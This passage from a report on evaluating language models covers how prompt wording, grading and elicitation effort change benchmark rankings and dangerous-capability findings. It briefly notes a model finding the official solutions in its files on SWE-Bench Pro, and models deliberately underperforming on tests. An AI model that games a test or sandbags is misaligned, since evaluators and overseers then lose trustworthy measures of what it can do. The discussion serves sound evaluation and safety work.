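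On MATH, where a rule-based program could recognise equivalent expressions, rankings were equally stable with both scoring methods. This supports the argument that good scoring removes much of the instability. The multiple-choice comparison is weaker evidence because switching to the judge also let the models write a response, perhaps with some reasoning, before choosing an answer.

Even with good scoring, changing the prompt template can change which questions a model gets right. Human graders checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 GPQA Diamond questions under all 12 templates. The model was right every time or wrong every time on only 52% of the questions. Its average score can still remain steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

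Scoring alone can also reorder models on larger leaderboards. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, asked models on its leaderboard to end each maths answer with a set phrase. A model that wrote "\boxed{5} cars" got no credit. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports the results of replacing the grading program and rescoring 3,751 models on 1,324 hard problems. The average score rose by 4.66 points, but DeepSeek models nearly tripled their scores because they usually box their answers. The top 20 in maths changed completely, and some models rose by 200 places or more on the overall leaderboard.

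The way answers are graded can also change how newer models rank. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-27B beat Qwen-3-32B on MMLU when a rule extracted the answers, but lost when people or a language model graded them. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that extraction failures among 36 models depended on the model's family and size, and that larger models made fewer formatting errors. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), however, better extraction left the rankings on a set of Korean questions nearly unchanged.

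When a language model judges the answers, the wording of its prompt can also change the ranking. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports rankings of four models under five paraphrases of the judge's prompt. When the judge marked factual answers as right or wrong, models changed position in 43.3% of the comparisons between paraphrases. When it rated conversations on another test, the order never changed.

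Extraction could well explain Llama's jump on GPQA, but it explains the MedCalc-Bench results poorly, because only the request for reasoning changed there, not the instructions or examples. Hua and colleagues varied the wording and answer format of their templates but did not compare reasoning strategies, so their results don't show that rankings would stay the same under a different strategy.

### Does the best strategy depend on the model?

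*StyleBench* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five reasoning styles on 15 open models, from 270 million to 120 billion parameters. One was ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Chain of draft and sketch of thought use very short notes, while tree of thought and algorithm of thought are meant to make the model explore alternatives or backtrack. The tasks were AIME, the Game of 24, GSM8K, logic questions (LogiQA) and common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA).

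Guo and colleagues conclude that the best style depends on both the model and the task. Step-by-step reasoning did best on GSM8K for small, medium and large models, and sketch of thought did best on LogiQA. The two exploratory styles had an advantage on AIME and the Game of 24, but only with models above 15 billion parameters.

Some of these differences are probably formatting effects. On CommonsenseQA, the best style for small and medium models barely exceeded 6%. The researchers attribute this to the models' lack of knowledge, but guessing among the five options would give about 20%. Another reason may be that the sample prompts ask for a "final numerical answer" in a box, while the options are labelled A to E. The paper also reports that small models often wrote extra symbols around their answers.

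The sketch-of-thought prompt was an exception because it included an instruction to put the letter in the box, with an example. If the LogiQA prompts followed the same templates, that instruction alone could explain why this style scored highest there.

The styles also differed in more than strategy, since the chain-of-draft prompt came with over 20 worked examples and the step-by-step prompt had none. The tree-of-thought prompt was an instruction to imagine three experts working together in one response, which is much simpler than the search Yao and colleagues ran on the Game of 24. The GSM8K, AIME and Game of 24 results are easier to trust because those answers really are numbers or expressions. But each model gave only one response per question, and the main comparisons average over groups of models, so they are weak evidence of which style suits a particular model.

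The experiment also tested whether a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could learn to choose a style for each problem. After training on examples with explanations, it picked chain of draft almost regardless of the problem and did no better than using a single fixed style.

An earlier comparison of strategies had fewer formatting problems. In *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*, Hebenstreit et al. (2024) tested ten prompts on six models from 2022 and 2023, using 198 questions and a score where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the answer key. GPT-4 gained the most from a prompt to work "in a step by step way", rising from 0.71 to 0.83, while Flan-T5, a smaller Google model, fell from 0.49 to 0.44. GPT-4 came first and GPT-3.5 second with all ten prompts. Three different models came third depending on the prompt, but their scores were so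 close that sampling error could explain the changes.

### Rankings across many prompts

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that rankings depend on wording. The researchers tested 20 models on 39 tasks and collected about 6.5 million responses. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the instructions by paraphrasing, and people checked the paraphrases for meaning. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's performance by 28% on average and raised a larger version's by 46%. On another task, T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another.

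The researchers measured agreement across many paraphrases with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every paraphrase gives the same ranking of the models and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. It was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder ones. The prompts for the harder tasks included an example of the answer format, which may explain the difference. The researchers also scored those tasks by exact match, so a model that ignored the format would have lost points for right answers. But the tasks and the number of models differed as well.

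On 15 of these 25 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. A few such pairs would turn up by chance if some of the models performed similarly, because roughly 200 paraphrases per task make nearly 20,000 pairs, and each paraphrase was tested on just 100 questions.

Reversals still occur with more recent models. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested changes that keep a question's meaning, such as typos, extra spaces and added quotation marks. A single change altered the ranking of six open models from the Llama and Qwen families in 63% of cases, counting even a swap of two neighbouring models. Some changes affected the ranking much more than others. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation left a rank correlation of about 0.9, equivalent to two swaps of neighbouring models, while quotation marks and line breaks lowered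 it to about 0.65.

Each test was a single run, so some of these changes are noise. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their estimate of prompt sensitivity an upper limit. Of the two commercial models they tested, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.6 points and GPT-5 lost 5.1 across four types of change, counting the worst version of each type. GPT-5 ran with minimal thinking, so its loss may be different at its normal settings. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy, but its average loss from word-level changes fell only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

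Small prompt effects can cause large changes in rank when many models have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three prompts. The typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, which is 14% of the gap between the best and worst models' scores. Yet some models moved by as many as seven places, mostly in the middle of the table, while the top and bottom groups stayed the same.

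Averaging over prompts makes the order more stable. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, analysed 15 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, using 100 prompt variants. After averaging over the variants, they could clearly distinguish the models on those subjects. When they asked how the models would rank on new subjects, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. The choice of subjects therefore created more uncertainty than the choice of prompt. This result is about an average over 100 prompts, though, so a leaderboard that uses only one could still have an unusual order.

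Changing current models' settings can also change their ranking. In Kryukov and colleagues' programming test, GPT-5.6 Luna rose from last of nine models at default effort to fifth at the highest effort, overtaking Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had been third.

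## What can a single-prompt score say about what a model is able to do?

A single-prompt score measures how well a model does with that prompt. A high score is good evidence that the model has the ability being tested, but a low score is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because a different prompt, more attempts or a better tool might reveal it. This matters most when a company or regulator treats a model as safe because of a low score.

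### Why success and failure count differently

A model can do a task if it succeeds in at least one realistic setup. One success can therefore show that the model has the ability, while a failure rules out only the setup the evaluator tried. Evaluators still need to check successes, because a model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question on GPQA or find the official solution in its files, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on SWE-Bench Pro.

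Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some ability, and that a model with the ability would show it under any given prompt 60% of the time. A genuine success raises the 30% to 100%. A failure lowers it only to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7} \approx 15\%$$

If the model fails under three unrelated prompts, the chance that it can do the task falls to about 3%. But if it fails under all three for the same reason, for example because none of them lets it run code, the second and third failures add no evidence and the chance stays at 15%.

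Too few attempts can also hide an ability. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has an 82% chance of failing ten in a row. Someone who can make 200 attempts and check each one automatically, as an attacker trying to break into a computer often can, has a 98% chance of at least one success. Ten straight failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and that limit applies only to the prompt tested.

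### Ruling out a dangerous ability

A developer that underestimates how much a model can help someone build a weapon may release the model without the safeguards it needs. This is more serious than the loss of some convenience to a shopper who underestimates a chatbot.

Developers make deployment decisions based on findings that a model lacks certain capabilities. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under its lower safety standard if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for the higher one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Such a finding depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out the capability. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the three models, seemed unable to do Kryukov and colleagues'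 programming tasks until they raised its reasoning effort, though that doesn't show that OpenAI's finding is wrong.

Evaluators can also decline to rule an ability out. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This is a weaker claim than saying it had observed those capabilities, but it can have the same consequences if a company's rules require it to show that a model is safe.

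A model may also score zero on a test about weapons because it refuses to answer, so the score is weak evidence of what it knows. Someone who gets around the refusals, or steals the model and retrains it, could still use whatever it knows. Evaluators therefore prefer to test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse.

Outside evaluators often have too little access to test a model thoroughly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers can usually only send prompts and read replies, and have little technical information. Two groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When testers must use the public product, its safety filters can hide what the model can do, and limits on the number of requests may leave them with too few answers to draw a statistical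 conclusion. The researchers argue that better access would make testers less likely to underestimate a danger, and also less likely to overestimate one, which can happen when they have too little time.

### Three meanings of capability

"Capability" can mean at least three different quantities. Let S(m, e) be the average score that model m would get over endless attempts with setup e, which includes the prompt, tools and settings. Then capability could be:

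- the score with one fixed setup, S(m, e₀);
- the average of S(m, p) over the prompts p that people would naturally write;
- the highest S(m, e) among all setups within a stated elicitation budget, such as a limit on money, time and tools.

The best score never falls as the budget grows. If the budget covers the fixed prompt and all the natural ones, the best score is at least as high as both the fixed-prompt score and the average. The fixed-prompt score can be above or below the average.

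In this invented example, three models solve maths problems. Prompt 1 is the benchmark's standard prompt, and prompts 2 to 4 are other natural ways of asking. The budget allows up to 20 setups, including code tools and long thinking, at no more than $5 per problem. All figures are percentages, and the highest score under each definition is in bold.

| Model | Prompt 1 (fixed) | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average of prompts | Best within budget |
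|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **72** | 58 | 56 | 58 | 61 | 74 |
| B | 66 | 68 | 65 | 69 | **67** | 71 |
| C | 55 | 60 | 51 | 62 | 57 | **84** |

The standard prompt happens to suit Model A. Model B is the best choice for a company whose customers phrase questions in their own way. Model C is the weakest with ordinary prompts but the strongest with code tools. If these tests measured a dangerous ability and a score of 80% required safeguards, only the last column would show that any model needed them.

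### Jo and Wilson's argument

Most benchmark reports don't state which of these quantities the score is meant to measure. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that they should. In their view, an evaluator infers an ability from a score, and that inference depends on a theory of what the ability is. AI evaluators usually leave this theory implicit, whereas psychologists who design tests for people state theirs openly.

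The usual practice of averaging right and wrong answers corresponds to classical test theory, which treats a result as a true score plus random error. The errors are assumed to average out to zero and to be unrelated to ability. Jo and Wilson think this is reasonable for people but not for language models, whose results shift systematically with the wording and settings. They propose adding these shifts to the equation:

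$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \varepsilon_i$$

Here φᵢ is the observed result on question i and θᵢ is the model's true score on it. The terms s, r and g are the effects of the phrasing xᵢ, the settings h (such as temperature) and the context c (such as a system prompt). Only εᵢ is random error. The assumption that s averages zero over all natural phrasings of the question separates θᵢ from the effect of phrasing. Capability then means average performance over those phrasings. A benchmark normally has one phrasing per question, and the same people tend to write them all, so the phrasing effects may not cancel out.

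Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, including spotting sarcasm and judging whether an argument is valid. They compared each model's accuracy on the original questions with its average accuracy over about 20 rewordings. The two scores differed by up to 15 percentage points, in either direction depending on the model and task. On a test of causal judgement, two larger models scored lower than smaller ones from the same families with the original wording, but higher after averaging. In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, the gaps were up to about 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat larger on GPQA.

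Each model answered every question 20 times, so randomness in its answers can't explain a 15-point gap. Faulty rewordings might explain some of it. One of the paper's samples asks whether "beer" or "wear" rhymes with "declare", but the reworded version offers "bear" or "wear", both of which rhyme with it. People had checked the rewordings, though, so the sample may just contain a typo.

Other theories give different answers from the same data. Item response theory estimates ability from the difficulty of the questions as well as the number answered correctly, so two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability scores. Jo and Wilson don't claim that any theory is the correct one, but they ask evaluators to state what a higher score means, what skills the questions share, which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed, and whether their conclusions would hold under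 a different theory.

They also consider the objection that benchmarks, as quick engineering tools, need no theory as long as higher scores correlate with better products. They accept that use but point out that people later cite the same scores as evidence about progress or safety.

Defining a model's ability as its average score across prompts works well for comparing models in ordinary use but poorly for ruling out dangerous capabilities. If one wording raises a score by 15 points, this definition counts the increase as a deviation from the model's true ability, even though an attacker would use that wording.

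### How much training is elicitation worth?

Prompt wording is only a small part of elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says elicitation could yield gains as large as those from increasing training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) "between five and twenty times", but gives no source for the figure.

The numbers probably come from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, December 2023), a review of published experiments. It found that most of the methods it examined improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by more than five, and some by more than twenty. Five and twenty are thresholds that these methods exceeded, not the ends of a range. Many of the estimates are lower bounds, and they cover fine-tuning (extra training on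 selected data) as well as prompts and tools.

The measure is called the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the help of a method, and a model without that help would need compute C′ to match it, the gain is C′/C. For example, one method for checking solutions step by step raised a maths score by about 8 points. A model trained with about 200 times as much compute had scored 20 points higher, 72% instead of 52%. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, the method is worth

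$$200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

times the training compute. On the same curve, five times the compute would add about 6 points and twenty times would add about 11.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per answer, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | About 10 times |
| Giving worked examples | Over 26 on one set of language tasks, less on others | 5 to 50 times |
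| Fine-tuning a model to use tools such as a calculator | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | Unchanged |
| An agent that searches through possible programs | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 times |
| A trained checker that picks from 100 solutions | Over 26 on a maths test | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on human instructions and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | Unchanged |

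The last row shows why a single multiplier can mislead. A huge multiplier may mean that the method helps a lot, or that more training of the original kind would hardly help with that task. Davidson and colleagues took their data from papers that introduced the methods, and the researchers who wrote those papers may have chosen tests that favoured their own methods. Davidson and colleagues don't have high confidence in any single estimate, though they think the set as a whole is informative.

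The figures also come from models that initially lacked most of these methods. Developers now train models to follow instructions, use tools and reason at length, so asking a late-2026 reasoning model to think step by step won't produce another ninefold gain.

### How much is left after a developer's own training?

An experiment by METR (2024), which tests AI agents, provides more direct evidence. It used 195 tasks that METR had not used to develop its agents, such as building a simple web server, fixing a faulty one and answering research questions with a browser.

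With the same simple agent program, the raw version of GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks (±2 points) and the version OpenAI had fine-tuned by June 2023 solved 30% (±6). That gain was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with METR's best agent. METR then tried to improve on 30% with better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38% (±6), but the increase was not statistically significant.

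METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise a model's abilities dramatically once a developer has fine-tuned it well. The gain METR measured was not statistically significant, but it could still be large. If the two error ranges are treated as independent, the result is compatible with anything from no improvement to a gain of about 16 points. METR says its estimates could be off in either direction. It spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5% may be too low. It also had only limited fine-tuning access to GPT-4, and a team with the model's full parameters might have gained more.

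More elaborate setups didn't always help. With the same model, two popular open-source agent programs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, scored noticeably lower than METR's simple agent program.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses that the amount of unelicited ability has stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4. The commenter reasons that reinforcement learning already draws out most of what a model can do on the kinds of tasks it trains on, at least with a similar amount of thinking. Models may still have unelicited ability on messier tasks, where success is hard to check. This view fits the weak effects of reflection and multiple-solutions prompts on maths tests, where answers are easy to check. It is less reassuring about dangerous abilities, many of which involve long practical work.

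### What academic papers leave out

Readers of a published study often can't tell how hard the researchers tried to elicit an ability. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

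The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. However, the researchers had to estimate most of the testing dates, because only 18.4% of the full texts included them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Authors who report dates may also choose models more carefully, so the true figure for all papers could lie between the two.

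Incomplete reporting is a problem regardless of those estimates. Only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off, a setting that can matter far more than the prompt. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A poor result from a small model with reasoning off can therefore be taken as evidence that AI can't diagnose patients.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, and they stress that a study's distance from the frontier doesn't measure how wrong its findings are, because a newer model might fail the same test. In one of their illustrations, several shortcomings together reduce a leading model's programming ability to 12% of its full level. Some of the steps change the model as well as the setup, so the figure isn't an estimate of what elicitation alone can do.

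### What the EU Code and company policies require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, such as helping people carry out chemical or cyber attacks. Companies can meet those duties by following the Code of Practice, but the Code is voluntary and they may show compliance by other means (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026.

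Appendix 3.2 of the Code, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires companies that sign it to use "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation and to minimise the risk of under-elicitation. It lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning, tools and extra computing time as examples. At a minimum, the elicitation must match:

- what the people likely to misuse the model could achieve;
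- how the company expects others to use the model, including similar tools and software.

One standard prompt could hardly satisfy both conditions. The appendix doesn't specify how many prompts or attempts to use, so companies and regulators must judge what counts as state of the art. Another appendix requires enough computing power for long and repeated runs, access to the version with the fewest safety measures, and engineers who can find bugs or refusals that lower scores. It gives 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks. These rules apply to full risk assessments, and companies may use lighter tests between them.

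The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) checked what eight companies had published against these requirements. Anthropic reported methods that included extended thinking, helpful-only models and prompts revised after studying failures. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts per task in its cyber tests. OpenAI reported 12 attempts on some cyber tasks and said that it used custom training and prompting where relevant, but did not say in which tests. The comparison found no mention of elicitation methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, though they may have used some without publishing them. It dates from November 2025, before enforcement began.

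In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI aims to measure the "full extent" of a model's capabilities. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the document, the framework treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on those capabilities. If a model deliberately underperforms on a test, the framework calls for finding a way to elicit its real ability or making a cautious upper estimate of it.

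Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that the risk is low. It doesn't specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the company thinks the field is changing too fast. Developers can then use better elicitation methods as they appear, but Anthropic acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

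### The case against heavy elicitation

Specialists' best score may be far above what ordinary users see, since few people would generate 100 solutions and train a checker to choose among them. The average score over natural prompts is usually more informative than the best score for a buyer or a study of how AI affects office work.

Heavy elicitation can overstate danger for the same reason. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk covers help given to "novices" with basic technical training. If experts spend weeks refining prompts, their score may not show what a novice could do. But an expert can publish a good prompt or program for novices to use, and most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues reviewed cost less than 1% of the original training. The Code's requirement to match elicitation to likely misusers is a reasonable compromise, but evaluators have to guess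 who those people are and what they will share.

Some methods add ability instead of revealing it. One project in the review fine-tuned a model on scientific papers and web pages, using about 10% of the compute of its original training. The resulting gain in maths is better described as an effect of further training than of elicitation. The gain still matters for safety if an attacker could afford the same training, but it doesn't show that the original model already had the ability.

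Picking the best of many prompts can also overfit the test, because of the winner's curse described earlier. Suppose 20 prompts all give a model a 30% chance of solving each of 50 tasks. With one attempt per task, the best of the 20 will score about 42% on average, by luck. METR avoided this inflation by testing on new tasks, which makes its modest result more credible.

If no amount of failure could count against an ability, evaluators could never clear a model. They can avoid this problem by stating a budget. It is almost impossible to prove that a model can't do something, but an evaluator can test whether any of 20 setups, at up to $5 per task, exceeds a given score. METR and Davidson and colleagues also suggest a safety margin for later improvements. If safeguards were required at 35% on METR's tasks, GPT-4 would have been cleared at the 30% it scored with the simple agent, but not at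 the 38% it scored with the improved one. A ten-point margin would have required safeguards after the first test, but it would also require them for some models that would never reach 35%.

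## How should evaluators choose, test and report prompts?

The right prompt depends on whether the evaluator wants to compare models, predict ordinary use or estimate an upper bound on capability. Anyone who picks a prompt by its score should pick it using one set of questions and test it on another, which is hard to do with benchmarks as small as AIME or GPQA Diamond.

### Matching the prompts to the purpose

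The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Network says evaluators should always grade every model in the same way, but how far they should standardise the prompts depends on the purpose.

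| Purpose | Prompts to test | Score to report |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing models under fixed conditions | The same prompts for every model | Difference on the same questions |
| Comparing models at their best | A prompt chosen for each model, with equal search budgets | Each chosen prompt's score on new questions |
| Predicting ordinary use | A sample of what users write | Mean and spread |
| Estimating an upper bound | Whatever works within a stated budget | Best score on new questions, with the budget |

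Using the same prompt for every model keeps the comparison controlled. But if the prompt suits one model badly, evaluators learn little about what that model could do with a better one.

None of these scores measures how much a model helps a person do something, which evaluators call uplift. The Network leaves uplift studies out of its document. NIST has published a separate draft on them, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and is taking comments until February 22, 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

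### What the institutions recommend

The Network's document builds on NIST's draft AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on January 30, 2026, with comments due by March 31. The Network still linked to the draft in July, so NIST had probably not published a final version by then. The UK AI Security Institute has a checklist for elicitation experiments, and METR (2024) published guidelines for testing AI agents.

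The Network, the institute and METR all want evaluators to keep the data for developing prompts separate from the data for the final score, and to look for trivial causes of failure, such as software bugs, before accepting a low score. The Network and the institute also ask for records of both what worked and what didn't. Readers can then see how many prompts the evaluators tried before choosing one.

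Guidance differs on how much effort evaluators should put into elicitation. The AI Security Institute tells its researchers to try every prompting technique that could improve performance, including chain-of-thought reasoning. METR wants evaluators to at least fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools. It lets them stop once they have fixed all the trivial failures and either dealt with every other major type of failure or dealt with the top five types and seen new ones appear. The Network is more flexible and asks only for as much elicitation as the evaluation's purpose requires.

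The Network and METR disagree most sharply about the final test. The Network uses the evaluation set only for the final score, after all tuning is complete. METR lets evaluators fix some types of failure even at that stage.

| Type of failure | One of METR's examples | What to do on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent submits its answer unchecked, with plenty of tokens left | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
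| Real | The model reasons incorrectly about a tricky technical concept | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The agent checks every step and runs out of tokens | Fix it, or leave it after trying to fix it on the development tasks |

An instruction to check the answer carefully could fix the spurious failure in this table but also cause the trade-off, so evaluators have to test it even after sorting the failures correctly.

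Repairs can change a score noticeably. Suppose a model gets 30 of 50 questions right, and a bug cut off the question in three of the 20 failures. The score is 60% if those three still count as failures and 66% if they count as successes. If the evaluator fixes the bug and reruns them, the model will on average get about two of the three right, for a score of about 64%.

Counting the three as successes makes sense for a cautious estimate of a dangerous ability. Rerunning them is fairer when comparing models, as long as the evaluator looks for the same bug in every model's responses. METR guards against abuse by having a third party check how evaluators classified the failures, and it treats a score that drops after repairs as a sign of gaming. METR calls its guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and says it had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

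Institutions also disagree about repeated runs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) criticises the draft for treating the number of attempts per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers run each task five times and want repeated runs and reworded prompts to be basic requirements. Two models can both average 70% even if one always fails the same 30% of tasks and the other fails different tasks each time. Users can work around the first model's failures much more easily, but evaluators can't tell the two models apart from a single run.

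### One procedure, step by step

This procedure combines most of the advice. It compares two models on GPQA Diamond, using the four prompts from the first section.

1. Write all the candidate prompts before seeing any scores, with the same answer format in each. Otherwise a difference between two strategies may come from the format.
2. Set aside five questions for exploration, and randomly divide the rest into a tuning set of 143 and an evaluation set of 50. Keep the mix of biology, physics and chemistry similar in both.
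3. Use the five exploratory questions to check that the software sends the whole prompt, finds the final answer, and leaves enough tokens to finish.
4. Run every prompt on every tuning question, with the same number of attempts for both models. Four attempts per question come to 2,288 answers per model.
5. Choose a prompt for each model by a rule written down in advance, such as keeping the default unless another prompt beats it by more than one standard error.
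6. Run the chosen prompt and the default on the 50 evaluation questions, with ten attempts at each. Do this once, and report the result even if the chosen prompt does worse.
7. Read the transcripts of failed attempts and a sample of successful ones. If a repair changes the score, report the score before and after.

The last step includes successes because reading failures alone can only raise a score. An evaluator would find the right answers that the grading program missed, but not the wrong answers that it accepted or the answers that the model looked up.

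The Network also suggests using the exploratory set to check that a provider is serving the model properly, by comparing the results with published scores. Five questions are too few to detect anything but a severe fault, so the tuning set is much better suited to this check. A model that should score 90% has a 59% chance of getting all five right, and a faulty version that scores 70% has a 17% chance.

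### How much a small evaluation set can show

The Network recommends 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for evaluation. On GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, that leaves 40 to 59 for the final score. If a model scores 60% on 50 questions, with one attempt at each, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.069$$

or 6.9 points. The 95% range runs from about 46% to 74%, which is too wide to separate most current models. On all 198 questions, the standard error would be 3.5 points. AIME is worse, since the same split would leave only six to nine of its 30 problems.

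More attempts per question reduce only the prediction noise described earlier. Suppose a model always solves half the questions, never solves 30%, and solves the other 20% half the time. Ten attempts per question would lower the standard error of its score only from 6.9 points to 6.2.

Extra attempts help far more when comparing two prompts on the same questions. If both prompts work equally well on every question for this model, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 4.5 points with one attempt per question and 1.4 points with ten. An evaluator with 50 questions can therefore judge whether the chosen prompt beats the default much more reliably than they can estimate the model's score on science questions in general.

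The tuning set also can't reliably distinguish between prompts with similar effects. With four attempts at each of 143 questions, the difference between two prompts has a standard error of about 1.3 points for this model. That is enough precision to detect a prompt that lowers the score by five points, as the direct-solution prompt did on average. But a prompt that truly adds one point would beat the default in only about three out of four tuning runs, even with no other candidates. The reflection-and-verification and multiple-solutions prompts changed average scores by less than one point, so choosing between them on GPQA Diamond would be close to choosing at random.

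The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and points out that the number of questions usually matters more than the share. A long automatic search may need most of the questions for tuning, but an evaluator choosing among only four prompts could be better off keeping more questions for the final score.

Evaluators can also tune prompts on related questions from outside the test. For GPQA Diamond, they could use the 250 questions in GPQA's main set that are not in Diamond, which would keep all of Diamond for testing. Those 250 did not meet Diamond's stricter standards, so some may have disputed answers, but that should matter less for choosing a prompt than for reporting a score. For AIME, they could tune on one year's problems and report on the next year's.

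### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting lets every question count towards the final score without letting any question help choose the prompt that answers it. For GPQA Diamond, it could work like this:

1. Randomly divide the 198 questions into five groups of 39 or 40.
2. Leave out the first group and find the prompt that scores highest on the other four.
3. Record that prompt's score on the group left out.
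4. Do the same for each of the other groups, then average the results over all 198 questions.

If yᵢ(p) is the score on question i with prompt p, and p̂₋ₖ is the prompt chosen without group k, the final score is

$$\frac{1}{198}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\;\sum_{i \in \text{group } k} y_i(\hat{p}_{-k})$$

At 60% accuracy with one attempt per question, the standard error is about 3.5 points, half that of the 50-question evaluation set. This standard error is approximate because the five choices of prompt rely on overlapping questions. The method takes no more computation than running every prompt on every question. With four attempts per question, that means 3,168 answers per model, slightly fewer than the procedure above requires.

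Cross-fitting corrects for the winner's curse. Suppose all four prompts are equally good for the model in the earlier example, and the model gets one attempt per question. If evaluators picked the prompt with the highest score on all 198 questions and reported that score, they would report about 61.6% on average. With cross-fitting, they would report 60% on average.

The five rounds may choose different prompts, such as the default in four rounds and the multiple-solutions prompt in one. The final score then estimates how well the model does when an evaluator chooses its prompt by this rule, rather than how well it does with either prompt alone. That makes the score a sensible basis for comparing models. A company that needs one prompt for its product can choose it using all 198 questions, but it should treat the cross-fitted score as an approximation for that prompt.

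Evaluators also have to choose the prompt mechanically. If an evaluator reads failures from all five groups and then writes a better prompt, every group has influenced the prompt, so the score is no longer independent. A program that searches for prompts avoids this only if it starts from scratch in each round, which takes five times as much computation as a single search.

### Equal search budgets

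Testing the chosen prompt on questions that weren't used to select it removes the inflation from lucky scores, but the comparison is still unfair if the evaluator tried more prompts for one model than for the other. Suppose each model's true score varies across prompts with a standard deviation of two points. The best of four prompts would score about 2.1 points above the average prompt, and the best of 20 about 3.7 points above it. A model tested with 20 prompts would therefore score about 1.7 points higher than an equally good model tested with four, even if the evaluator always identified the best prompt.

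Developers can easily create this advantage without meaning to, because they have usually spent months learning which prompts suit their own model. An outside evaluator can avoid it by giving every model the same list of prompts. But that list may favour the model that whoever wrote it knows best, so it helps to include each developer's recommended prompt and test every prompt on every model.

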